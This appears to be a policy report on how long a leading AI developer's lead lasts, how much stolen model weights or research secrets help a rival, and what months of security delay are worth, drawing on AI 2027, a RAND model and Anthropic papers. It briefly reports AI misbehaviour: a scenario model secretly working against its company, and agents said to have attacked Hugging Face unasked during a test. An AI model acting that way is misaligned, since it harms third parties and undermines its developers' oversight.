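*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland et al., 2025) illustrates this with a research multiplier of 100. If ordinary research halves the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 every year, automated researchers working 100 times as fast would halve it every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the automated ones would hit them after 18 to 37 days. The cost would then stop falling, having halved five to ten times, which makes training roughly 30 to 1,000 times cheaper.

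Now add a follower six months behind that copies nothing. After six months its own models are good enough to automate its research, and it starts on the same stock of improvements. If *N* is the number of months of ordinary progress still available, *f* the follower's multiplier and *g* the leader's, then

months between the leader and the follower reaching the limit = lag + *N* ÷ *f* − *N* ÷ *g*

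With the leader's multiplier at 100, this gives:

| Follower's multiplier | Five years of progress available | Ten years available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 months | 125 months |
| 3 | 25 months | 45 months |
| 10 | 11 months | 17 months |
| 100 | 6 months | 6 months |

If the follower's research speeds up as much as the leader's did, the lead ends abruptly after six months, however large it was. With ten years of progress available, the leader's software would be about 1,000 times more efficient than the follower's for nearly five months, and the follower would then catch up in five weeks. But a follower that can't automate its research, perhaps because it lacks chips, would need five to ten years to catch up.

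Copying would help the slower followers substantially. In Gan's model of diffusion, if the leader has stopped advancing, the time a follower needs to catch up grows only with the logarithm of the gap. If diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month, a gap ten times as wide takes at most 22 months longer to close.

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose five to ten years of ordinary progress as an example, and nobody knows the real figure. Ho gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in software efficiency, which would take nearly 17 doublings. The limit is also a long way off at today's speeds. If AI multiplies the speed of progress by 2 or 3, as METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies, five to ten years of ordinary progress would take between 20 months and five years.

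Even if both developers reached the same limit in software, the one with more chips could run more copies of its models. The leader could also use its months ahead to develop other technologies. Anthropic expects advanced models to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and better chips would give the leader something new to improve.

### RAND's model of a lasting lead

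A leader can also turn better models into income and income into more hardware. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models two economies that compete in this way. They differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and other capital they have. Sytsma measures each gap as a logarithm, so a gap of 1 means that the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. Once any initial head start has faded, and with the symbols simplified, the gaps change like this:

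yearly change in technology gap = *λ* × technology gap + *β* × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = *γ* × technology gap − *δ* × deployment gap

yearly change in hardware gap = *μ* × income gap − *ε* × hardware gap

The sign of *λ* matters most. If it is negative, knowledge spreads and the technology gap shrinks by itself, halving every five years at −0.14. If it is positive, better models help to build better ones and the gap grows by itself. Other terms link the technology gap to the gaps in adoption and hardware. Developers learn from running models at scale (*β*), businesses adopt better models more widely (*γ*), and a richer economy buys more hardware (*μ*). Followers also catch up in adoption (*δ*) and hardware (*ε*).

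With *λ* positive, the leader pulls away whatever the other values are. With *λ* negative, it can still pull away if adoption and technology improve each other faster than both advantages fade:

*β* × *γ* > |*λ*| × *δ*

Suppose both advantages fade at 20% a year, which makes the right-hand side 0.04. If *β* and *γ* are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the gap grows.

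A shortage of hardware changes the condition, because an economy learns only from the models it can run. What matters then is how much of its extra income the leader puts into hardware:

*β* × *μ* > |*λ*| × (*ε* − *μ*)

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, *β* is 0.2, *μ* is 0.05, and the technology and hardware advantages each fade at 15% a year. The left-hand side is 0.010 and the right-hand side is 0.015, so the gap lasts a long time but doesn't keep widening. It would keep widening if *μ* rose above about 0.064. Sytsma treats *μ* as roughly the share of national income that goes into AI infrastructure, so the threshold is a little over 6%. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was running at about 0.4% of world output.

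Sytsma calls the runaway case a decisive economic advantage. Each gap widens the others, and the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter. To estimate how often this happens, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each with randomly chosen values. The follower caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's. In the rest, the gap grew so slowly that the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

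*λ* was positive in 96% of the simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, and these took about ten years on average to reach it. But Sytsma drew *λ* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of all the simulations had a self-reinforcing technology gap from the start. That implies that nearly 80% of the simulations with a positive *λ* reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. The simulations show how much the outcome depends on *λ*, but they can't show how likely a positive value is. Sytsma doesn't offer them as a forecast.

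Both ends of the range are open to question. For the top, Sytsma takes Forethought's estimate that automation might make software progress about four times as fast, counts half of that progress towards better technology, and assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after ideas have spread. Nobody has measured that share. The calculation gives the speed at which the gap would widen, about 0.5 a year, but Sytsma uses this figure as the rate at which the gap multiplies. The two agree only when the leader is 2.7 times ahead. Beyond that, the simulated gap widens faster and faster, while the estimate supports only steady widening.

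The fastest diffusion in Sytsma's range halves the technology gap in 2.3 years, while in Gan's example the gap halves in six and a half months. Gan's numbers are illustrative, and Sytsma is describing the technology of a whole economy, which probably spreads more slowly than methods for training models. Still, followers have stayed within months of the leaders since 2023, so assuming slow diffusion is generous to the leader.

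The simulated leader also never runs out of improvements, because *λ* keeps the same value for 20 years. If *λ* were 0.3 for one year and then fell to −0.15, the technology gap would grow by 35% and return to its starting size two years later, provided nothing else added to it. Sytsma notes that the gap would level off at a very large but finite size if followers caught up faster the further they fell behind. The report's opening page calls falling behind "essentially permanent" once the loops take hold, but its conclusion says that a decisive advantage need not be permanent and that rivals can in principle contest it.

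The simulations are more useful on the length of the leader's head start, which Sytsma set at 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Lengthening it from 3 months to 24 raised the share of 100-fold outcomes from 46% to 62% when investment responded quickly, and from 39% to 58% when it responded slowly. The follower caught up in 20% to 24% of simulations throughout. A longer head start therefore made runaway outcomes more extreme but not more common. If that is right, extra months of lead are worth most when the lead would have compounded anyway.

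Sytsma also tested what a follower could do after the leader's income had reached five times its own. A package of measures that slowed the leader's technology and hardware growth prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases where *λ* was negative, but in only 6% where it was positive. Acting earlier worked better, especially when *λ* was positive. Sytsma doesn't model theft, but a rival that believed *λ* was positive would have good reason to try it early.

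### Whether a short lead could be decisive

In Sytsma's account, the leader takes years to become dominant. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, had argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a much shorter lead might be enough. He was answering people who thought that one developer could come to dominate the world only if its AI improved in a sudden jump. A "soft takeoff" is slower, like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

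The argument was that, since industrialisation, a country 30 years ahead of its rivals could plausibly have conquered them. If progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and a company that hoarded its discoveries might keep one for several years.

Readers first disputed the historical comparison. One argued that the Germany of 1939, moved back to 1910, would have run out of fuel before conquering western Europe, because the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied its army. The same reader noted that the United States invaded Afghanistan with roughly a 30-year advantage in weapons and still suffered a political defeat. Another noted that the argument shifts from countries to companies, and a single company 30 years ahead would be much weaker than a country 30 years ahead.

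Others doubted that hoarding discoveries would be profitable, because a company that did so would earn less than rivals that sold theirs and, in an economy growing that fast, would soon be unable to afford the chips. One reader suggested that the company could sell the results and keep the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. AI companies now do roughly that, although rivals can capture some of the method's value through distillation, or training their own models on the outputs.

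In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo (2021) withdrew the central argument of the original post because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, which differ in the same way as the capability gap and the lag. According to Kokotajlo, none of the commenters had found this mistake. Kokotajlo compared the leader and follower to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If the leader makes only 10% of its progress itself and takes the other 90% from public research, most of the acceleration is like a strong wind blowing on both cars. The distance between them then hardly grows, and the time between them shrinks.

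If a leader is 100 ideas ahead when everyone gains 100 ideas a year, its lead is 12 months. If public research then speeds up tenfold, even a lead that has grown to 150 ideas is less than two months' work for a follower gaining 1,000 a year. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

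That conclusion applies to a leader that depends on everyone else. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough to dominate. A reader also asked whether dominance depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. If so, the gap in capability matters, not the lag in time, and automation could give a leader a decisive advantage even if the lag stayed at six months.

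### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

Anthropic is more confident that a lead can last. It argues in a May 2026 paper that a developer with more chips runs more experiments, finds more algorithmic improvements, and uses its better models to build their successors. The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic hopes for, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is still growing. In the other, Chinese developers remain only a few months behind because they still get American chips and use American models for their own research.

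Anthropic gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months. As a rough check, the Institute for Progress's estimate implies that, without distillation, each doubling of the American advantage in computing power would add about 3.25 months to the lead. Anthropic cites a study that puts the advantage at about 11-fold if Washington tightens its controls, which would give a lead of about 11 months. A 24-month lead would require a 170-fold advantage. Chips might therefore get the United States close to the bottom of Anthropic's range, and the rest would have to come from compounding that Anthropic expects but doesn't measure.

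Even so, Anthropic describes the competition as ongoing and warns that calling it a race "can give the false impression that there is a finish line". It says a country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by adopting them faster.

Anthropic would profit from its recommendations, which include limits on its competitors' chips and government support for exports of American AI. This gives it an incentive to describe a long lead as both achievable and urgent.

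In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding compares Anthropic's policy papers to religious dogma and accuses the company of "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". That criticism seems fair when applied to the 12-to-24-month figure, but less so when applied to the argument about chips, where Anthropic cites Chinese executives who say that shortages are holding them back. The measured lag can't settle the matter yet, because the new chip restrictions only began in late 2026.

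### How long the lead has to last

Nobody has to decide whether a lead would be permanent before deciding whether to delay a theft. The lead only has to outlast the period in which someone could use it, and the rule of thumb from the start of this report gains a third term:

useful months protected = the smallest of the theft delay, the time the rival needs to catch up, and the time the leader needs to use its lead

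In computer security, even a temporary lead could give defenders enough time to repair important software. Anthropic says that with access to Claude Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Suppose that defenders need nine months with a new model of this kind to repair the most important software, and that security measures delay the model's theft by 12 months. If a rival can build an equal model in six months, the defenders will be only two-thirds finished when it arrives. If automated research has lengthened the rival's catch-up time to 18 months, the defenders will finish three months before the theft.

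Other uses of a lead take longer or have no clear end. In Sytsma's simulations, a leader with self-reinforcing technology needed about ten years to become 100 times as rich as its rival, and a 12-month delay covers only about a tenth of that. Anthropic wants a lead partly to give democracies room to set the rules for AI, which could take any length of time. But it expects that a government could field some new military capabilities within weeks of getting the model. A leader might also not recognise its chance. One of Kokotajlo's readers expected several AI systems to hold a decisive advantage at different times and never act on it, because they couldn't be sure they had it.

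Even in the extreme case in *AI 2027*, the lead would still be worth protecting. If the leader used up ten years of software improvements in five weeks, it would have nearly five months at the limit before an equally fast follower six months behind started to close the gap. If thieves took the weights in the sixth week, the leader would lose almost all of that time. The stolen model wouldn't go out of date, because the leader would have no better software to move on to.

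## What a stolen research model would do for the thief

The leader keeps building better models after a theft unless it has run out of improvements, so the stolen copy starts to go out of date immediately. The thief's gain depends on how much research it can do with the copy before the copy is out of date.

### What comes with the weights

A thief can use the leader's model at its full capability as soon as it gets the copy running, without paying the leader's prices or facing its limits on AI research. The stolen model may also be one the leader hasn't released. The thief can read the model's reasoning, which American companies now hide from customers, and use it to train its own smaller models more effectively.

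Stealing a research model lets the thief skip training it. In *AI 2027*, the leading company's first research model takes 4 × 10²⁷ calculations to train, 200 times as many as GPT-4. A rival with a sixteenth as many chips would need 16 times as long to repeat that run. The thief can also run many copies of the model as programmers and research assistants.

The stolen model file doesn't contain the code that trained the model, the training data, the practice environments or the results of failed experiments. The thief's staff can't learn from it why the leader chose one method over another, so they have to work out how to build the next model themselves. The stolen model can help by writing new training code, and the thief can train the copy further, but both need chips, which don't come with the file.

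Running experiments takes more chips than running the AI researchers. In June 2027 of the scenario, the leader uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of its best model and 25% for experiments. A thief with half as many chips could run the same number of copies on 12% of them, with plenty left for experiments. With a sixteenth as many chips, running that many copies would take 96% of them and leave almost nothing for experiments.

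The stolen model also speeds up only the thief's own research. If a follower gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader, as in Gan's example, tripling the speed of its own research makes its overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

### A theft worked through month by month

*AI 2027* is a forecast from April 2025, written as a story about a fictional leading American AI company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. *AI 2027* estimates that stealing Agent-1's weights could speed up China's research by nearly 50%. It attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and half to more chips, so Chinese models would improve at most about 25% faster overall.

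By mid-2026 DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. China's intelligence agencies think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, but by then they might not be able to steal it.

Under the scenario's numbers, a state might wait because stealing a later model would gain it more. Suppose that, without stealing, the thief would match each model six months after it could have stolen it. Stealing Agent-1 would let it make nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress in those six months, a gain of three months. Agent-2 triples OpenBrain's ordinary pace. By the time the thief could steal Agent-2, it would already have a model like Agent-1 of its own, so Agent-2 would double its speed from 1.5 to 3 times the ordinary pace, a gain of nine months.

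A thief that can steal only once therefore does better to wait if its chance of succeeding later is more than one in three. If the leader is visibly preparing much tighter security, that chance falls, and the thief has a reason to take the weaker model right away.

In the story, China waits and steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and OpenBrain detects the theft. The US government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, but these do little immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

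DeepCent gets Agent-2 running and trains it further. By August it has a research multiplier of 10, which OpenBrain reached in June, so it is two months behind. OpenBrain's multiplier is now 25. If DeepCent had stayed six months behind, its models would have resembled OpenBrain's in February, with a multiplier of about 3. On these figures, the theft more than triples the speed of DeepCent's algorithmic research in August, but DeepCent still works at less than half OpenBrain's speed. AI 2027 attributes the remaining gap mainly to DeepCent's shortage of chips. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, nearly all of it working for DeepCent, while OpenBrain alone has 20%.

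Agent-2 would have been of little use by then if DeepCent hadn't improved it. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 3 at the time of the theft to 4 in March and 10 in June. If each figure holds until the next one, OpenBrain makes 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress between February and August, and an unimproved copy of Agent-2 would be that far behind. Automated research therefore makes a stolen model more valuable on the day of the theft, but the model also loses that value sooner.

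The theft also makes it harder for the American side to be careful, even though the thief hasn't overtaken it. In September OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that its newest model is secretly working against the company, and they ask to stop using it until they understand why. One argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. According to AI 2027's short summary, the theft worsens the pressure to compete by reducing the American lead.

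### How the scenario compares with events

*AI 2027* sets the theft in February 2027, so events haven't tested it yet, but several of the conditions leading up to it resemble what has happened. Chinese models were about six months behind in 2026. The scenario gives China 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to China. In the scenario, OpenBrain's latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 implies a multiplier of 2 to 3, which matches the scenario's schedule or is slightly ahead of it, although METR's full range is much wider.

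China's AI industry looks less centralised than it is in the scenario, where the government starts merging AI companies' research in mid-2026 and builds a site with enough power for the world's largest computing cluster. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours still described an industry of separate technology giants and start-ups. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A country whose chips are spread across many companies would find it harder to use a stolen model than DeepCent does in the scenario.

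*AI 2027* has also changed its dates. Notes added to it explain that 2027 was the single most likely year at publication, and that the median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 it moved its median for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding of a company's best engineer faster and more cheaply, to a year and a half later, though it still treated 2027 as a serious possibility. If the coder arrives later, a model worth a state's one chance at theft probably arrives later too, which leaves more time to improve security.

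### How quickly the thief falls behind again

How long a real thief could stay close to the leader depends largely on its chips, and estimates of the American advantage vary:

- 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 times China's computing power.
- Epoch AI's count of chips by destination implies about seven times, since 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States.
- AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses a figure of five.
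- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and five American companies over 70%, a ratio of about 14.

The estimate by ownership leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out smuggled chips, which made up roughly a third of China's total by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Executives at Chinese AI companies put the gap higher. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*, they described American infrastructure as 10 to 100 times larger and said that the shortage forces them to concentrate on current projects.

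On Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a thief and a leader that have the same model on the day of the theft drift apart like this:

months behind = months since the theft × (1 − √(thief's chips ÷ leader's chips))

With a sixteenth of the leader's chips, the thief takes four months to make the progress the leader makes in one, so by then it is three months behind.

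| Leader's advantage in chips | Thief's pace with the same model | Months behind after 4 months | Months behind after a year | Months until it is 6.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (all of China against one company, as in *AI 2027*) | 71% | 1.2 | 3.5 | 22 |
| 5 times (AI Futures Project) | 45% | 2.2 | 6.6 | 12 |
| 7 times (Epoch AI, by destination) | 37% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 16 times (80,000 Hours) | 25% | 3 | 9 | 9 |

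The last column shows how long a thief that started 6.5 months behind, as Chinese developers did in late 2026, would take to fall that far behind again after one theft if it copied nothing afterwards. With a sixteenth of the leader's chips, it would take about nine months. If it also copied the leader's discoveries at the rate in Gan's example, it would be about five months behind after a year, rather than nine months behind.

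A stronger stolen model wouldn't change these figures. In Gan's equations, a better model speeds up research by the same factor for whoever has it, so the thief gets the same boost at each level as the leader did, only later. But with a stronger model, being a month behind means a larger gap in ability.

Gan also calculates how many chips a follower that copies nothing would need to avoid falling further behind. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so to stay six months behind, the follower needs half the leader's computing power, which is what the leader had six months earlier. By the same reasoning, a follower with a sixteenth of the chips would settle 24 months behind, and stealing one model would narrow that gap only temporarily.

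The square-root relationship between chips and research pace is an assumption, and in the scenario chips matter more. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power. With an equally good model, the square root would give it 71% of OpenBrain's pace, but it manages about half, though some of the difference may come from its weaker model. If pace were proportional to chips, a thief with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would be nearly four months behind after four months.

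The right ratio also depends on who is competing. A government that stole a model would probably put as many chips as it could into one project, while America's chips would remain divided among competing companies. Epoch AI estimates that Google, the largest owner, held about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, only two and a half times China's 10%. The top row of the table is closest to that ratio, so one theft could be worth almost two years.

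However, not all of China's chips would be suitable. Chinese companies get much of their access to American chips by renting them in other countries, and it would be risky for a state to run a stolen American model in someone else's data centre. American companies could also pool their chips. In the scenario, the White House has a plan to do this if its lead is threatened, and pooling would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. DeepCent would then have a fifth of OpenBrain's chips instead of half, which is the situation in the second row of the table.

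China can't easily make up the shortage itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. If these forecasts are right, the benefits of later thefts would fade faster than those of earlier ones.

### Whether one theft would be enough

A thief that can steal repeatedly needs far fewer chips. Suppose it has a sixteenth of the leader's chips and steals the newest model every four months. It would catch up with the leader at each theft, fall three months behind before the next, and average a month and a half behind. With one theft a year, it would fall nine months behind between thefts and average four and a half. To stay less than 6.5 months behind throughout, it would have to steal a new model at least every eight or nine months. The lags would be longer if each model were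 already some months old when stolen.

The scenario has only one successful theft of weights, which some readers found naive. One author replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up, but gave two main reasons for stopping at one. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another attempt harder and slower to prepare, and China had less to gain because it was only two or three months behind for most of 2027.

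The second reason fits the arithmetic above, because a thief can't gain more months than it is behind. A rival two months behind gains at most two months by stealing a new copy. Those two months still matter a great deal when the leader makes a year of algorithmic progress every month, as OpenBrain does by June.

An outside researcher who commented on the story before its release thought China would probably have stolen the weights again. Developers were relying less on model size and more on the later stages of training, and the researcher thought the abilities gained there would be especially hard to protect. A rival can also copy some of them by distillation. But the researcher also pointed out that OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes really good at the end of 2027, so even two thefts would give China two-thirds of them. Research moves so fast in the story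 that a thief has time for only a few operations that each take months.

Repeated theft is therefore most plausible if progress is slow enough for the thief to prepare each attempt, but then the thief has less to gain because copying by other routes already keeps it close to the leader. The thief would gain most if the leader's research were accelerating and its security weren't improving. In the scenario, the American government tries to end that situation after the first theft.

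### Stealing the methods instead

A rival that can't get the weights might still get the leader's algorithmic secrets, the methods and experimental results used to build the model. Dean's security forecast for the scenario sets separate security levels for weights and secrets, and predicts that secrets will be significantly harder to protect. The most important discoveries from a month of research might fit into about ten pages of text, or about 10 kilobytes, and Dean's levels for secrets are meant to prevent the loss of even 1 kilobyte a month. The weights take up about 2 terabytes, roughly two billion times that 1 kilobyte. When Dean wrote, about 1,000 employees of the leading company had broad access to such discoveries and could probably reproduce them from memory.

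Dean expects the number of employees with this access to grow to about 2,000 in 2026. Once AI does most of the research, the company can cut that number to 200, and then to about 100 by the end of 2027. The forecast assumes that at the peak about 1% of these people pass information to a foreign state. If that share stayed at 1% and applied to each person independently, the chance of at least one leak would be 87% with 200 people and 63% with 100. Dean expects one spy to remain until August 2027 in the story, and secrets to be fully protected only in 2028.

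Protection for weights comes sooner in the forecast, but still too late to prevent the theft. OpenBrain reaches level 3, enough to stop criminal syndicates, in 2026, but moves to level 4 only after China has taken Agent-2. Going from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year, even as a top government priority. Dean partly relied on anonymous polls at security workshops, where most respondents expected a state to steal a leading American model before 2030. Many thought level 5 would require government help and take more than six months. These are guesses by people who work in security, who may be both better informed and more inclined to worry.

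Stolen secrets supply much of what the weights leave out, including the reasons for the leader's choices and the results of its failed experiments. They help with the thief's next model as well as its current one, until the leader finds something better. But a thief that has only the secrets must still pay for training. In the scenario, Russia routinely steals American companies' secrets but gains little because it has no serious AI project of its own.

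Stolen weights are worth more to a rival that is short of chips, since they contain the results of a training run it couldn't do itself. A rival with nearly as many chips as the leader could use the leader's secret methods to train an equal model within months, so it would gain less from the weights. A rival that stole both the weights and the methods could run the leader's current model and start on the next one, limited only by its supply of chips.

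This weakens the case for protecting weights alone. Leaked secrets are one form of diffusion. If leaks doubled the share of the gap that a follower closes each month in Gan's model, the longest possible lag would fall from 9.4 months to 4.7, however well the leader guarded its weights. A follower with few chips might not be able to use the secrets that quickly. By August in AI 2027, DeepCent has received the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, but it can't steal either model and has to train its own with half as much computing power as OpenBrain. AI 2027 predicts that DeepCent will fall further behind.

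## What a month of delay would be worth

A thief whose stolen copy will soon be out of date has good reason to take it early. Security makes the thief wait, and the wait is worth more the longer the rival would need to build an equal model by itself. Let *L* be that time in months, counted from the day the leader finishes the model. Let *s* be the number of months the rival needs to steal the model under present security, and *d* the extra months that better security adds. Then

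months of exclusive use gained = min(*s* + *d*, *L*) − min(*s*, *L*)

where min means the smaller of the two numbers. This formula is this reference's own. It refines the earlier rule of thumb by subtracting the months in which the leader would have had the model to itself anyway.

Nobody has published a value for *s*, but it is probably small. IFP states that AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced state hackers from stealing model weights. If *s* is one month and better security adds 12 months, the leader gains five months when *L* is six months, close to the lag most testers measured in 2026. It gains all 12 when *L* is 24 months, but a lag that long would probably require the leader's research to speed up a great deal while followers copied much less.

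| Months the rival needs by itself (*L*) | Gain from a 3-month delay | From 6 months | From 12 months | From 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 12 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| 24 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 23 |

When *L* is 6, a five-month delay does as much good as preventing the theft for ever.

In practice a government has to choose its level of security before it knows *L*. An extra month of delay is therefore worth a fraction of a month equal to the probability that the rival would still be behind. Suppose there is a 60% chance that *L* is 6, a 25% chance that it is 12 and a 15% chance that it is 24. The first five months of delay are worth a full month each, the next six are worth 0.4 of a month each, and later ones are worth 0.15 of a month each. A 12-month delay gains about seven and a half months on average. So even someone who thinks a long lead is unlikely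 should want about five months of delay, and the disagreement is over how much to spend on further delay.

Measures that lengthen *L* can't replace security. IFP puts the American lead at about eight months and thinks tighter chip controls and less distillation might, at best, extend it to over two years. But if the rival can steal each model after a month, the leader has it alone for one month whether *L* is 8 or 24. Delaying theft by another 12 months would give the leader eight months alone with the model in the first case and 13 in the second. The chip controls would still help by leaving the rival with fewer chips to run its copy on.

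### What the thief loses

We can also measure the delay by the research that the thief can't do:

progress denied to the thief = months of exclusive use gained × (its multiplier with the stolen model − its multiplier without it)

If the stolen model would have made the thief's algorithmic research 1.5 times as fast, the same speedup as from the first research model in *AI 2027*, then the thief loses 6 months of ordinary progress by going without it for 12 months. This assumes *L* is at least 13 months. If *L* is 6 months, the thief loses only 5 months of use and 2.5 months of progress.

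Now suppose the stolen model would triple the pace of ordinary research and the thief's own models already raise it by half. The thief then loses 18 months of progress from a year's delay if *L* is long, and seven and a half months if *L* is 6. The thief loses about seven times as much progress with the strong model and a long *L* as with the weak model and a short one.

These figures are upper estimates. They cover only algorithmic progress, and a thief with few chips couldn't get the full multiplier from the stolen model. They also measure the same months as the first formula, from the thief's side, so adding the two would count those months twice.

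### A separate delay for each model

A company that protects one model for a year gains little if thieves take the next model the day it is finished. Suppose a leader finishes a new model every four months, *L* is long, and a theft takes 13 months. If thieves have to start over with each model, they get each one 13 months after it is finished, and the leader keeps a 13-month lead for as long as its security holds.

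But much of the work of a theft may be getting inside the company, and thieves who are inside may be able to take later models almost at once. In that case they get the first model after a delay of 13 months, the second after nine, the third after five and the fourth after one, and nothing the leader builds afterwards is protected. The delay for the first model is the same, but it is shortest for the strongest models, which are worth most to a thief. To keep the lead, the company would have to detect and remove the thieves, or keep each new model somewhere they can't get to through the old break-in.

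Protecting one model also helps protect the next. A rival that steals a research model can use it to build something like the leader's next model sooner, so a theft shortens *L* for every later model.

If the leader wants the time to repair important software, it could limit its strictest security measures, and the inconvenience they cause, to the period from the start of training until the repairs are done. But it might not know beforehand which model will need this protection, and Dean estimates that security good enough to resist a determined state takes about a year to build. The company would therefore have to build the system early and switch it on only when a model needs it.

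### What the leader would do with the time

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed using part of the American lead in AI for safety (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test, attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that in six to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet.

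Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. They can now learn a great deal from studying models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time for better testing and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

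But Amodei writes, in a passage that Qian quotes, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. If the lead is eight months, as IFP estimates, the United States can't safely take the year or two that Amodei wants unless China slows down too or the lead grows. The United States could safely slow down by a little more than its lead, because followers that learn from American models would also slow down somewhat.

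Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft, alongside limits on chips and distillation, to preserve what he calls "breathing room", which a theft would reduce. His proposal for legal speed limits allows a rough calculation of what a month of delay would be worth. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for these limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

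If each wait delays the leader by its full length and the rival doesn't slow down, an eight-month lead is enough for 17 waits of 14 days, four of 60 days or two of 90. But if the rival steals each model after a month and can use it as well as the leader can, the lead is too short for even one 60-day wait.

A rival with few chips couldn't use a stolen model very well, but a cautious leader might still have to plan as if it could. Suppose a leader expects to build a far stronger system in eight months at full speed. It thinks a thief with the same starting model and a fifth of the chips would need 40 months, but it can't rule out ten. If the leader won't risk coming second, it can take at most two extra months. If the rival first had to spend at least 12 months building the starting model, the shortest time the leader couldn't rule out would be 22 months, and it could take 14 extra months.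 The theft therefore removes 12 months of possible delay, even though the thief would probably finish years behind.

Other uses of the time don't require the leader to slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* that defenders can use a new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get the same abilities. The American government's early access programme gives them 30 days for this. Biological vulnerabilities are harder to fix in advance. IFP recommends defences including stocks of respirators, equipment that cleans indoor air and a national early-warning system for new pathogens. A few months' lead would be too short to build these from nothing, but could be enough to finish them if the work were already under way.

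### Whether anyone would slow down

Qian replies to Amodei that the United States will never feel far enough ahead to slow down. She infers from American policy that policymakers think a bigger lead is always better. Chinese models have stayed clearly behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but people keep finding other reasons to fear that China is about to win.

One such reason is electricity, since China generates about twice as much as the United States. Qian answers that China lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI, and that a slowdown wouldn't change this. Another is data, but she points out that Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and that developers now rely less on raw text. She cites an estimate that the first stage of training, which uses that text, fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. If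 fears like these drive policy, a longer measured lead won't remove them, and "get ahead first" will always be an argument against any limit on speed.

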